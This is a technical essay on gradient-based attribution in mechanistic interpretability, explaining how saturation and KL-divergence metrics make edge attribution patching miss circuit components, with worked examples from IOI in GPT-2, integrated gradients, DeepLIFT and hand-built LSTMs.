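# Zero gradients and saturation in gradient-based attribution for mechanistic interpretability

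## Circuits, patching and the gradient shortcut

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain what a neural network does by the computation inside it. For language models, the usual result is a circuit, a subgraph of the model's components and connections that researchers claim carries out a given behaviour. To find a circuit, they have to decide which of many thousands of connections matter. They can disturb each connection in turn and measure the change in the output, but this takes a long time, so many methods instead estimate the effect from a gradient, the slope of the output with respect to the value the connection carries. A gradient only describes how the output responds to very small changes in that value. If the output is flat around the current value, the estimate is near zero even when a larger change would move the output a good deal, and the circuit can miss an important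 connection. A common cause of this zero-gradient problem is saturation, where a function's output hardly responds to further change in its input.

### The model as a graph

A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each one as a vector, which passes through a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, which move information between token positions, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network that processes each position separately. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this process as a running sum, in which each head and MLP adds its output to the vector at a position. This sum, called the residual stream, equals the token's initial vector (its embedding) plus the outputs of all earlier components. After the last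 layer, the model rescales the sum and converts it into logits, one number for each possible next token, where a higher logit means a higher probability.

An attention head computes three vectors at every position: a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one position's query with another position's key gives a raw score for how much the first should draw on the second. A softmax turns the scores into weights by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, so the weights are positive and sum to one. The head's output is the weighted sum of the values, passed through one more linear map. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer, divides the dot products by √d, where d is the length of the query and key vectors. The stated reason was a suspicion that large dot products push the softmax into regions where its gradient is extremely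 small. In such a region, one position typically has nearly all the weight, and a small change in the scores barely changes the weights.

Because components only add to a shared sum, one can draw the model as a directed graph, called its computational graph. The nodes are the input embedding, the heads, the MLPs and the logits. An edge carries one node's output to a later node's input, and since that input is the sum of everything before it, nearly every node has an edge to every node downstream. GPT-2 small, the model that circuit researchers study most, has 12 layers of 12 heads. If each head takes separate inputs for its queries, keys and values, there are 31,320 edges into heads, 1,014 into MLPs and 157 into the logits, for a total of 32,491. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) gives the same total. *EAP-GP* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) lists 231,877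 edges for GPT-2 medium and 2,235,025 for GPT-2 XL.

### Patching one prompt pair

The standard test case is indirect object identification (IOI). In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tested GPT-2 small on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the correct next word is "Mary". They measured the logit difference, which in this example is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". It averaged 3.56 over 100,000 such sentences, and the model preferred the correct name in 99.3% of them. They traced the behaviour to 26 attention heads. Some detect that a name has occurred twice. S-inhibition heads then steer attention away from the repeated name, and name mover heads copy the remaining one to the output. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) also chose this task, because the answer is a single token and the template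 varies in controlled ways.

To find out which parts matter, researchers pair this clean prompt with a corrupted prompt that differs in one detail. Hanna and colleagues replace the second "John" with a third name, "Sally". No name now repeats, so nothing in the prompt favors Mary over John, and the average logit difference drops from 3.80 to 0.03. Neel Nanda explained in *Attribution Patching* (2023) that a prompt activates many circuits at once, including ones that detect that the text is English or that a name should come next. Keeping the two prompts nearly identical makes those circuits behave alike on both, so they largely cancel out of the comparison.

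To apply activation patching to a single head, we first run the model on the corrupted prompt and store the head's output. We then run the model on the clean prompt, replacing that head's output with the stored one, let all later layers recompute, and measure the metric. If the logit difference falls from 3.80 to, say, 2.90, the head's effect is −0.90. Patching an edge is more selective because only one downstream node receives the corrupted value, while all the others still receive the clean one.

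Patching effects can be positive or negative. Wang and colleagues patched only the direct route from each head to the logits, using corrupted sentences with three unrelated names. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer first, then head) greatly reduced the logit difference, while patching 10.7 or 11.10 raised it considerably. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 lower the logit of the name they attend to, and Wang and colleagues called them negative name movers.

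Activation patching can also miss important components, even though it doesn't use gradients. Nanda illustrates this with logic gates. Suppose a behaviour needs either head A or head B, and both are active. Corrupting A alone changes nothing, because B suffices, so A looks unimportant. Patching from the clean run into the corrupted one reveals both heads, but misses them if the behaviour needs A and B together. Wang and colleagues found this kind of redundancy in GPT-2 small, where backup name mover heads take over the copying only when the regular name movers are disabled. A gradient method that reproduced activation patching perfectly would miss the same components.

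Patching takes a lot of compute because it needs a separate forward pass for each edge and each prompt. With the 1,000 IOI sentences that Hanna and colleagues generated, testing every edge of GPT-2 small once takes about 32 million passes. GPT-2 XL would need more than two billion, each of them slower. Automated Circuit Discovery (ACDC) automates the work by patching edges recursively and discarding those with little effect, but it still needs many forward passes.

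### The linear estimate

Nanda's answer was attribution patching. Take one activation a in the clean run, and let M(a) be the metric as a function of that activation, with the prompt fixed and everything downstream free to respond. Write a′ for the corrupted value. A Taylor expansion around the clean value gives

M(a′) = M(a) + (a′ − a) · ∇M(a) + terms of second order and higher.

Activation patching measures M(a′) − M(a) exactly. Drop the higher terms, and what remains is the attribution score:

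score = (a′ − a) · ∇M(a).

The score is a dot product because an activation is a vector. For example, if the clean value is (2, 1), the corrupted value is (1, 3) and the gradient is (0.5, −0.1), then the change is (−1, 2) and the score is −0.5 − 0.2 = −0.7, so the estimated effect of patching is to lower the logit difference by 0.7. This estimate is exact if M is linear between the two values. If M curves, the estimate can have the wrong size or even the wrong sign.

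For edges the additive structure of the transformer helps. Patching the edge from node u to node v adds u′ − u to v's input and touches nothing else, so the score is

score(u → v) = (u′ − u) · g(v),

where u and u′ are the clean and corrupted outputs of node u and g(v) is the gradient of the metric with respect to the input of v. All edges into v share the same g(v). One forward pass on the corrupted prompt supplies every u′, one forward pass on the clean prompt supplies every u, and one backward pass from the metric supplies every g(v), since backpropagation computes these gradients on its way down anyway. Three passes thus score the whole graph, whether it has thirty thousand edges or two million. Even for the coarser job of scoring each head at each position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL, Nanda put the speed-up over activation patching at about 30,000 times.

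Nanda also described the edge version, as a form of path patching. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, turned it into an algorithm for finding circuits and named it edge attribution patching (EAP). Nanda patched clean activations into the corrupted run and took the gradient on the corrupted prompt, whereas Syed and colleagues expanded around the clean run, as above. This choice determines where a flat spot makes the estimate inaccurate, because a function can be flat at the clean value and steep at the corrupted one.

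EAP did better than ACDC on two of three tasks at recovering circuits that earlier studies had worked out largely by hand. This is odd because EAP only approximates the operation ACDC relies on, and the accuracy of the approximation does not explain it. On a docstring-completion task in a small model, Syed and colleagues compared EAP scores with real activation patching and found only a weak match (R² = 0.27). In their interpretation, EAP overestimated effects roughly twofold. For the outlying edges they examined, the metric changed steeply at first and then levelled off, so the initial slope overestimated the effect of the full change. This kind of overestimate adds an unnecessary edge to the circuit, while a curve that is flat at first and steep later produces a false negative.

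Nanda had expected trouble of both sorts. In his own IOI experiments the estimate was good for head outputs and for queries, keys and values. It was bad for the whole residual stream and for the first MLP, where a patch changes a large share of the sum and a linear approximation has little claim to hold. He also warned about:

- attention weights, MLP neurons and output probabilities that start in a saturated region and leave it when patched;
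- the normalisation step before each layer, which distorts the gradient when a patch is large;
- long chains of nonlinear steps between the activation and the metric;
- behaviour that depends on two features changing together.

When a patch moves an activation out of a saturated region, he wrote, the linear approximation can show no effect even though activation patching shows a large one. He recommended using the method to generate hypotheses and then checking them with slower tests, so he worried much more about false negatives than false positives. A follow-up patch quickly reveals a false positive, but few people go back to check a component that scored zero. He asked other researchers to look for these false negatives.

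### From scores to a circuit

After averaging each edge's score over many prompt pairs, the researcher chooses which edges to keep. The simplest rule takes the n edges with the largest absolute scores. Using absolute values allows the circuit to include components like the negative name movers. Keeping only the edges that help would give a circuit that performs better on the task but leaves out parts that shape the model's behavior. Hanna and colleagues preferred a greedy search, which starts from the logits and at each step adds the highest-scoring edge that leads into a node already in the circuit. This produced more faithful circuits in their experiments.

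The next step is to prune nodes that have no incoming or no outgoing edges in the circuit, along with their remaining edges. A node with no incoming edges would receive only corrupted input, which makes it equivalent to a node outside the circuit, and a node with no outgoing edges cannot influence the logits. Removing one node can leave another without incoming or outgoing edges, so pruning repeats until no such nodes remain. The greedy search never produces nodes without outgoing edges, but it can produce nodes without incoming edges. A single missing edge near the input can therefore cause pruning to remove a whole chain of high-scoring edges.

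The last step checks faithfulness, the degree to which the circuit reproduces the full model's metric when every edge outside it carries corrupted activations. The model runs on the clean prompt. At each node, edges inside the circuit deliver whatever their source computes during this run, and all other edges deliver stored values from the corrupted run. (Some researchers substitute averages or zeros, and the choice is disputed.) Let m be the circuit's metric under this treatment, b the full model's metric on clean prompts and b′ its metric on corrupted ones. Normalised faithfulness is

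(m − b′) / (b − b′).

For IOI, b is 3.80 and b′ is 0.03, so a circuit with a logit difference of 3.05 scores 3.02 / 3.77, or about 0.80. A score of 0 means the circuit does no better than the corrupted model, and a score of 1 means it matches the full model. A circuit can score above 1, for instance if it omits heads that lower the logit difference. A logit difference of 4.20 would give a score of 1.11. Hanna and colleagues aimed for circuits with 1–2% of the edges, about 325 to 650 in GPT-2 small, and a faithfulness of at least 0.85.

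This final test uses only forward passes, so a gradient error can affect the result only by changing which edges are selected. Two methods that select the same edges get the same faithfulness, however much their scores differ. An estimate that is off by a factor of two does no harm if the edge is still selected, but an edge the circuit needs will carry corrupted activations in the test if its estimate is near zero. Poor faithfulness does not by itself show that gradient errors are to blame, because the selection also depends on the number of edges kept, the search rule and the practice of scoring each edge in isolation. For comparison, Hanna and colleagues therefore also built circuits from real activation patching scores, which contain no approximation error.

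## Why a flat function gets a zero score

A function with one input and one nonlinearity is enough to produce a false negative. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). ReLU (rectified linear unit) returns its argument if positive and 0 otherwise, so f(x) equals x for x < 1 and 1 for x ≥ 1. If the clean value is 2 and the corrupted value is 0, patching changes the output from 1 to 0, an effect of −1. But the attribution score is (0 − 2) × 0 = 0, because the gradient at x = 2 is 0.

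Taking the gradient at the corrupted value instead doesn't fix this. The slope at 0 is 1, so the estimated effect has size 2, twice the true size.

### Averaging the gradient along a path

Sundararajan and colleagues wanted to score the input features of a network, such as the pixels of an image, against a baseline input that represents the absence of any signal, such as a black image. Their method, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x. The score of feature i is

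IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ dα, with the derivative taken at x′ + α(x − x′).

In the example the baseline is 0 and the input is 2, so the point on the path is 2α. The slope is 1 while α is below ½ and 0 afterwards. The average slope is therefore ½, and the score is 2 × ½ = 1, the full change in the output. (The sign is positive because the path runs from baseline to input, while patching went from clean to corrupted.)

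This works for any number of inputs, in the sense that the scores always add up to the change in the output. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness, and it follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. Let g(α) = F(x′ + α(x − x′)) be the output along the path. By the chain rule,

g′(α) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∂F/∂xᵢ.

Integrate both sides from 0 to 1. The left side becomes g(1) − g(0), which is F(x) − F(x′). On the right, each term of the sum becomes one IGᵢ. So

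Σᵢ IGᵢ = F(x) − F(x′).

A ReLU network has kinks, but its output is continuous, so we can apply the theorem to each smooth stretch of the path and add the results. If only one input differs from the baseline, only that input's attribution can be nonzero, so it must equal the whole change in output, even if the function is flat at the end of the path.

In practice, a sum over evenly spaced points approximates the integral, and some points must fall on the sloped part of the function. With five points in the example (0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2), two have slope 1, so the score is 2 × 2/5 = 0.8. With 25 points it is 0.96. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the sum within 5% of the integral, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a highly nonlinear translation model. They recommended checking that the scores add up to the change in the output, and adding points if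 they don't.

Another option is to add the second-order term of the Taylor series at the clean value. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) splits the error of attribution patching into ½ δᵀHδ plus a remainder, where δ is the change in the activation and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the metric. The second-order term doesn't change the estimate for f, because the second derivative at 2 is also zero. It helps a little for a smooth function such as tanh, which levels off at −1 and 1. When the input to tanh moves from 3 to 0, the true effect is −0.995. The first-order estimate is −0.030, and the second-order term adds −0.088, for a total of −0.118, which is still only 12% of the true effect.

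The second-order term is more useful as a warning. Zhang and Wang divide its size by that of the first-order estimate, and treat a ratio near 1 as a sign that the error may be as large as the estimate. In the tanh example the ratio is about 3. They also propose a multi-step correction, which cuts the change into K pieces and recomputes the slope and curvature at the start of each. Like integrated gradients, this samples the steep part of the function.

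They also found that the shape of the patched component's own activation function does not predict the error. Across three model families, the curvature of the whole downstream network was 2 to 66 times the local curvature, and the correlation between the two was close to zero (r = 0.04). A neuron on a steep part of its own curve can still feed into a flat function later in the network.

### Two inputs that can replace each other

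Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, illustrated saturation with a network that has two inputs, y = 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b). For inputs of 0 and 1 its values are:

| a | b | y |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

At a = b = 1, the sum is past the kink, so the gradient with respect to each input is zero. Setting either input alone to 0 leaves y at 1, and y drops to 0 only when both are set to 0. This formula expresses the "either head A or head B" case that Nanda described for activation patching.

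Both examples have a zero gradient and an input that matters, but the gradient misestimates the patching effect only in the one-input example, where the effect is −1. In the two-input example, the patching effect of each input is 0, so the gradient is exactly right. The problem there is the choice of experiment, because changing one input at a time can't detect something that happens only when both change. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of mechanistic interpretability, covers both problems when it warns that EAP scores may not fully capture "nonlinear or interaction effects".

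Running activation patching on a sample of components will expose an error like the one in the first example, but it will also give zeros in the second. To find the inputs in the second example, a researcher has to patch them at the same time or, as in Nanda's example, patch clean values into the corrupted run.

Integrated gradients can give a redundant input a zero or nonzero score, depending on which inputs change along the path. If input a moves from 0 to 1 while b stays at 1, y is 1 throughout and a scores 0, which agrees with single patching. If both move together, y = 1 − ReLU(1 − 2α), the slope with respect to each input is 1 for the first half of the path, and each scores ½. EAP-IG is closer to the second case. *Beyond Patching* (2026) describes its path as a straight line between the corrupted and clean input embeddings, so every activation in the model changes. Its scores can therefore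 differ from single-edge patching even if the integral is computed exactly, and for redundant components that may be an advantage. The scores also don't necessarily add up to the change in the metric, because activations inside the model generally don't follow straight lines even though the embeddings do.

The division of the joint effect between a and b is partly a convention. If the path raises a first and then b, a scores 1 and b scores 0. In the opposite order, the scores are swapped. Completeness holds for all these paths because it only fixes the total. Sundararajan and colleagues proved that the straight line is the only path that always gives equal scores to inputs with interchangeable roles and equal values. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that such uniqueness results fix the path and the class of methods in advance, so the method still depends on assumptions.

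Integrated gradients can divide credit oddly even along a straight path. For min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), it assigns the whole change to x₁. Averaging each input's effect over the two orders in which the inputs could change gives each input ½. Sundararajan and colleagues called a preference for one result over the other "somewhat subjective". That seems right to me only if the purpose is to share out credit, because a circuit that has to compute the minimum needs both inputs.

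### Replacing slopes with differences

Shrikumar and colleagues proposed DeepLIFT, which compares every neuron's activation with its activation on a reference input. For a nonlinearity with one input, DeepLIFT replaces the slope with the ratio Δoutput/Δinput, with both differences measured from the reference. These ratios pass backwards through the network much as gradients do, so a single backward pass computes all the scores.

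In the two-input example, take a = b = 0 as the reference. The ReLU's argument goes from 1 to −1, a difference of −2, and its output goes from 1 to 0, a difference of −1, so the ratio of the output difference to the argument difference is ½. The argument falls by one for each unit of a or b, and y falls by one for each unit of the ReLU's output. The two minus signs cancel, so a and b each score ½. An earlier version of the method, in *Not Just a Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016), rested on the same observation that a ReLU can carry information by being off, even though its gradient is then zero.

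The drawback is that finite differences don't obey the chain rule, so the result can depend on how a network is wired. Sundararajan and colleagues gave two networks that compute the same function:

- ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))
- ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

At x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, with a reference of (0, 0), both outputs are 1. The difference rule gives scores of 1.5 and −0.5 in the first network, but 2 and −1 in the second. Integrated gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 in both, because it uses only derivatives of the whole function.

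### Hao's hand-built networks

Small formulas prove that the error can occur, but not that it is common. Shrikumar and colleagues found that integrated gradients did about as well as gradient times input (the attribution score with a baseline of zero) on a network trained to recognise handwritten digits, which they took as a sign that saturation was not a common problem there. It is hard to tell how often the error occurs in a trained network, because nobody knows which scores are correct.

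*Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs* (Hao, 2020) avoided this by setting the weights of several networks by hand. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) reads a string one symbol at a time and keeps a memory called the cell state. Gates with values between 0 and 1 control what enters, stays in and leaves that memory. One task was to decide whether a string of the letters a, b, c and d contains any of the pairs ab, bc, cd or dc, where the two letters must appear in that order but not necessarily side by side. The network solves it with seven counters. Four count the letters, and three count the letters that complete one of the pairs.

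Each count goes up in steps of v = tanh(u), and Hao used u to set the degree of saturation. The step is 0.537 at u = 0.6. At u = 8 it is 1.000 to three decimals, and a small change in the input barely affects it. The derivative of the step with respect to the input is u(1 − tanh² u), which is 0.42 at u = 1, 0.005 at u = 4 and 0.0000036 at u = 8.

Hao scored the string accb for values of u from 0.6 to 64. Only the a and the b matter, because they form the pair. At u = 8, gradient times input gave zero for all four letters. The network's logit for "True" was 0.762, higher than the 0.642 at u = 1, so the scores had vanished without any loss in the behaviour they were meant to explain. Integrated gradients still gave nonzero scores at u = 64.

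Those scores, however, differed visibly between u = 8, 16 and 64, even though the three networks classify every string identically and their counter steps differ by less than 0.001. Hao concluded that, in practice, nearly identical networks can get different attributions. I suspect the numerical integration caused these differences. In this design, raising u affects the "True" logit exactly as scaling up the input does, and beyond u = 8 the extra scaling only lengthens the flat part of the path, so the exact integrals should hardly differ. At u = 64, though, each step makes 99% of its rise in the first 4% of the path, and only two of the sum's 50 evenly spaced points fall there.

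Another of Hao's networks supports this reading. It predicts the next closing bracket in a string, and its tanh units are so saturated that integrated gradients also gave zeros everywhere. By completeness, an exact integral could not give all zeros, because the predicted bracket's logit differs between the input and the all-zero baseline. The sampled points must have missed the steep part. The check that Sundararajan and colleagues recommended would have revealed this error.

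The string aacb reproduces the two-input problem inside a network. Either a can form the pair with the b, so deleting one a changes nothing. Gradient times input scored both a's at zero, and so did occlusion, which intervenes on the input by replacing one symbol with zeros and measuring the change in the output.

Hao then compared the methods by deleting the highest-scoring letter from a string, rescoring, and repeating until none of the four pairs remained. Better scores should require fewer deletions. For the counter network, integrated gradients required deleting 47.5% of the string on average, close to the best possible 42.7%, compared with 65.7% for gradient times input and 96.1% for random deletion. Hao also built a second network for this task, which tracks a state instead of counting. For that network, integrated gradients required deleting 94.9%, hardly better than chance, while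 occlusion required 52.6%. So a method can handle saturation well in one network and still give poor scores in another, even when the two networks agree on how to classify every string.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) had a different problem. It starts with the output score and passes it backwards, giving each input to a unit a share proportional to its contribution to the unit's sum. Hao tested LRP on a network that decides whether a string has more a's than b's, using a counter that goes up for each a and down for each b. The counter returns to zero after equal numbers of both, so it contributes nothing to the next sum, and every letter up to that point gets a score of zero.

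The gates in this network have the value σ(m), where σ is the logistic function, which approaches 1 as m grows. With a smaller m the memory leaks slightly and the counter doesn't return exactly to zero. Hao ran LRP on 1,000 random strings, each with at least one such balanced beginning, and counted how often LRP left it blank:

| m | Gate value | Average counter at balance | Accuracy | Blank beginnings |
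|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.982 | −0.00874 | 90.1% | 0.2% |
| 6 | 0.998 | −0.00132 | 99.8% | 6.5% |
| 8 | 1.000 | −0.000181 | 100.0% | 42.1% |
| 10 | 1.000 | −0.0000246 | 100.0% | 92.3% |
| 12 | 1.000 | −0.00000333 | 100.0% | 99.8% |

Saturated gates cause these zeros, but not through a vanishing gradient, since the slope of tanh is largest at 0, which is the counter's value. The score is zero because it multiplies the gradient by the activation, and the activation is zero. A reference value other than zero might help, but a more accurate gradient would not.

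### Transformers with known circuits

Hao scored input symbols in LSTMs, rather than edges in transformers. An equivalent test for circuit discovery would use a transformer whose true circuit is known. The tool Tracr can compile a short program into one, but most of the resulting weights and activations are zero, so it is a poor stand-in for a trained model. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) trained new transformers to follow Tracr's circuits.

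Their training combined three objectives. The new model had to give the right output. When they swapped in activations from another input at a component in the circuit, the model's output had to change in the same way as the blueprint's. When they did this at a component outside the circuit, the output had to stay the same. They trained each of the 16 models in their main evaluation until it met both swapping conditions on every validation example. The tasks were small, such as removing repeated tokens from a sequence or classifying words by whether their length is odd or even.

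Gupta and colleagues then measured how well five discovery methods ranked the true edges above the false ones, using the area under the ROC curve (1 for a perfect ranking, 0.5 for chance). EAP did worst. ACDC, which patches edges directly, scored higher than EAP in about 91% of pairings (p = 0.00006). A version of EAP that uses integrated gradients, with ten points on the path, beat plain EAP in about 89% of pairings (p = 0.0006). The difference between that version and ACDC was not significant (p = 0.10), but with only 16 models the test could easily have missed a modest one. Gupta and colleagues took this version from work on sparse feature circuits, not from Hanna and colleagues, so the result doesn't automatically apply to EAP-IG.

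We would expect this if flat spots made EAP miss true edges. Gupta and colleagues inspected the gradients by hand, found them very small, and suggested that training the models to perfection could be the reason, but did not test this. Small gradients alone wouldn't make EAP miss true edges, because shrinking every score by the same factor leaves the ranking unchanged. The gradients would have to shrink more for some true edges than for the false ones. The models are also tiny and each runs a single algorithm, so this may happen more or less often in language models.

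The loss function can also be flat. Gupta and colleagues scored edges on the classification tasks with cross-entropy loss, which is close to its minimum when a model gives nearly all the probability to the correct answer. The slope of the loss is then close to zero, regardless of what the earlier components compute.

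## Metrics whose slope vanishes on the clean prompt

Where cross-entropy loss only comes close to its minimum, Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, another common metric in circuit research, is exactly at its minimum on the clean prompt, however well or badly the model does the task. It measures how far one probability distribution is from another. If p is the model's distribution over next tokens in the clean run and q is its distribution after a patch, then

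D(p‖q) = Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ).

This is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. Attribution patching takes the gradient in the unpatched clean run, where q equals p. The function is at its minimum there, so the gradient is zero. Syed and colleagues made this argument briefly when they introduced EAP.

### Deriving the zero

Let z be the logits after the patch, so that ln qᵢ = zᵢ − ln Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). The clean distribution p stays fixed and sums to one, which gives

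D = Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ − Σᵢ pᵢzᵢ + ln Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

The first term doesn't depend on z. Differentiating the second with respect to zₖ gives −pₖ, and differentiating the third gives qₖ, so

∂D/∂zₖ = qₖ − pₖ.

The gradient with respect to the logits is the patched distribution minus the clean one, so it is zero for every token before any patch. Backpropagation multiplies this vector by the derivatives of each earlier step, so every g(v) and every edge score (u′ − u) · g(v) is also zero.

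The components themselves can be as responsive as you like. Take a model with two possible tokens and a single activation a, where the logit difference is 4.595 × a. The clean value of a is 1, which gives the right token a probability of 0.99. The corrupted value is 0, which gives it 0.5. Everything up to the logits is linear, so no component can saturate. Patching produces a divergence of

0.99 ln(0.99/0.5) + 0.01 ln(0.01/0.5) = 0.676 − 0.039 = 0.637 nats

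(nats are the unit when the logarithm is natural). The attribution score is (0 − 1) × 0 = 0.

The computed values may not be exactly zero, because rounding leaves tiny differences between q and p. The software can then still sort the edges and return a circuit of the requested size without warning.

### The first term that survives

The next term of the Taylor series is quadratic. If a patch changes the logits by δz, then for small changes

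D ≈ ½ δzᵀ (diag(p) − ppᵀ) δz,

where diag(p) is the matrix with the clean probabilities on its diagonal. This is half the variance of the logit changes, with each token weighted by its clean probability. A patch that raises all logits equally has no variance and no effect on the distribution.

In *Jacobian Scopes*, Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) derived the same term for changes to a model's input tokens. They noted that it contains only the network's first derivatives. The second derivatives drop out because they are multiplied by q − p, which is zero.

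In the two-token example, the quadratic term is ½ × 0.99 × 0.01 × 4.595² = 0.105. This is better than zero but only about a sixth of the true 0.637, because the softmax is itself nearly flat at a probability of 0.99 and the patch moves the probability far from that value.

With two tokens, the quadratic term equals ½ p(1 − p)s², where s is the ordinary attribution score for the logit difference. On a single prompt p is fixed, so ranking components by this term gives the same order as ranking them by |s|. With a full vocabulary, the distribution can move in many directions. Liu and colleagues keep only the direction in which a small change to the final hidden state moves the distribution most, and backpropagate from the hidden state's component in that direction. The matrix comes directly from the logits, so a single backward pass is enough. They reported that dropping the other directions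 reduced faithfulness only slightly, though they were scoring input tokens, not edges inside the model.

### Why researchers chose KL

ACDC introduced KL divergence to circuit discovery. It removes an edge if doing so raises the divergence from the full model by less than a threshold. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) recommended KL partly because it works for any next-token task. KL compares whole distributions, so the researcher doesn't have to name a right and a wrong answer, as a logit difference requires.

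The other reason was that KL is never negative. A circuit's logit difference can be above or below the full model's, which makes it hard to decide whether an edge helps. If the aim is to match the full model, and removing a head raises the logit difference, that is an improvement when the current circuit is below the target and a deterioration when it is above. The decision therefore depends on which edges the algorithm has already tested. In one run of a modified early version of ACDC, the logit difference on the IOI task ranged from 1.5 to 5.0, while the circuit Wang and colleagues had found by hand had a logit difference of 3.55.

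KL also did better in the experiments. Conmy and colleagues measured how well ACDC recovered edges from published circuits, using the area under the ROC curve:

| Task | KL divergence | Task-specific metric |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 0.869 | 0.589 |
| Greater-Than | 0.853 | 0.461 |
| Docstring completion | 0.982 | 0.972 |

In Greater-Than, the model completes a sentence such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" and should choose a later year. The recommendation to use KL was sound for activation patching, where KL was attractive because it has a fixed minimum at the full model's behaviour. But the gradient is zero at that minimum, so a gradient method gets no signal there.

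One result in the same paper seems to contradict this. As a baseline, Conmy and colleagues adapted an older method for pruning attention heads, and their version takes the absolute value of the attribution patching score. With KL as the metric, it scored 0.789 on indirect object identification, 0.693 on Greater-Than and 0.805 on docstrings, even though the derivation above implies that every component's score should be zero. Rounding error may explain this. They normalised the scores within each layer, which would magnify tiny values, and rounding errors at the logits still pass back through the network's real derivatives, so they could carry some information about which components reach the output. Using zeros instead of corrupted activations should also change the scores, yet the Greater-Than and docstring results stayed the same to three decimals. These figures are therefore poor evidence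 that KL gradients on the clean prompt work.

Syed and colleagues avoided the problem by scoring edges with the task-specific metrics from Conmy and colleagues' paper. Two of their three tasks use logit-based metrics. The Greater-Than metric is the total probability of the valid years minus that of the invalid years, and probabilities also have a flat region.

### Probabilities close to 0 or 1

With two tokens, the probability of the correct token is p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ), where d is the logit difference. Its slope with respect to d is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and falls to 0.0099 at p = 0.99. In the example, the patch lowers d by 4.595, so the linear estimate of the fall in probability is 0.0099 × 4.595 = 0.045. The true fall is 0.49, almost eleven times the estimate.

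Log probability doesn't fix this. Its slope is 1 − p, or 0.01 in the example, so the estimated fall is 0.046 when the true fall is 0.683. Log probability works better when p is close to 0, because its slope there is close to 1, whereas the slope of the probability vanishes near 0 as well as near 1. The logit difference has slope 1 everywhere, and its estimate in this example is exact.

On a single prompt, the shrinkage is less harmful than it looks, because switching between probability and log probability doesn't change the order of the scores. By the chain rule, the gradient of p is p times the gradient of ln p, so the switch rescales every component's score by the same factor. KL does lose the order, because its gradient on the clean prompt is zero, which makes every score zero.

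Averaging the estimates over prompts can rank components wrongly. Suppose head A acts only on a prompt where the model gives the right token a probability of 0.99, and head B only on one where it gives 0.6. Patching either head lowers the probability to 0.5. The true effects are 0.49 and 0.10, but the estimates are 0.045 and 0.097, so B ranks above A. A probability metric thus gives little weight to the prompts on which the model is most confident, and a component that acts mainly on those prompts can be left out of the circuit. Whether this happens in Greater-Than depends on how much probability the model gives to invalid years. If it gives them a good share, the slope is still substantial.

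### What a logit difference leaves out

In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) favoured the logit difference as a metric for patching in general. They wrote that most patching effects are linear and additive in the logits, whereas probability exaggerates effects near a threshold and suppresses them elsewhere. They also warned that log probability can saturate and can't control for a patch that boosts the right and wrong answers together.

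Suppose the model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.70, "John" 0.02 and all other tokens combined 0.28. A patch that raises the logits of both names by 1 increases the probability of "Mary" to 0.85 but doesn't change the logit difference between the names. *How to think about activation patching*, a post on the Alignment Forum, counts this as an advantage because the logit difference filters out the circuits that decide whether to output a name at all. This is an advantage only if the researcher isn't looking for those circuits.

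Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) used log probability for their main results in *AtP*, a Google DeepMind study of attribution patching, although they acknowledged that the logit difference is linear in the final logits and might therefore favour the method. They objected that the logit difference depends on the answer to the corrupted prompt, which may not be meaningful if several completions are plausible. In their IOI example, the clean prompt is "When Michael and Jessica went to the bar, Michael gave a drink to", and the corrupted prompt replaces the second "Michael" with "Ashley". The drink could now go to Michael or Jessica, so choosing "Michael" as the corrupted answer is somewhat arbitrary. Log probability needs only the clean answer, "Jessica".

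Kramár and colleagues also compared the loss with the logit difference and the log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), on the 12-billion-parameter model Pythia-12B. They found some evidence that the choice made little difference to their corrected version of attribution patching. Part of this agreement is automatic. The gradient of the log odds is the gradient of ln p divided by 1 − p, so the loss and the log odds must rank the estimates identically on a single prompt pair. The log odds deserve more attention than they get, since they don't require a wrong answer for comparison and don't level off as p approaches 1, although they still respond to a patch that boosts both names.

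### Keeping KL and moving the gradient

A researcher who wants to track the whole output distribution can keep KL and take the gradient at another point, most obviously on the corrupted prompt, where q − p is generally not zero. This takes no extra computation, but the slope there can be far too steep. In the two-token example, it gives an estimate of 2.25 when the true divergence is 0.637.

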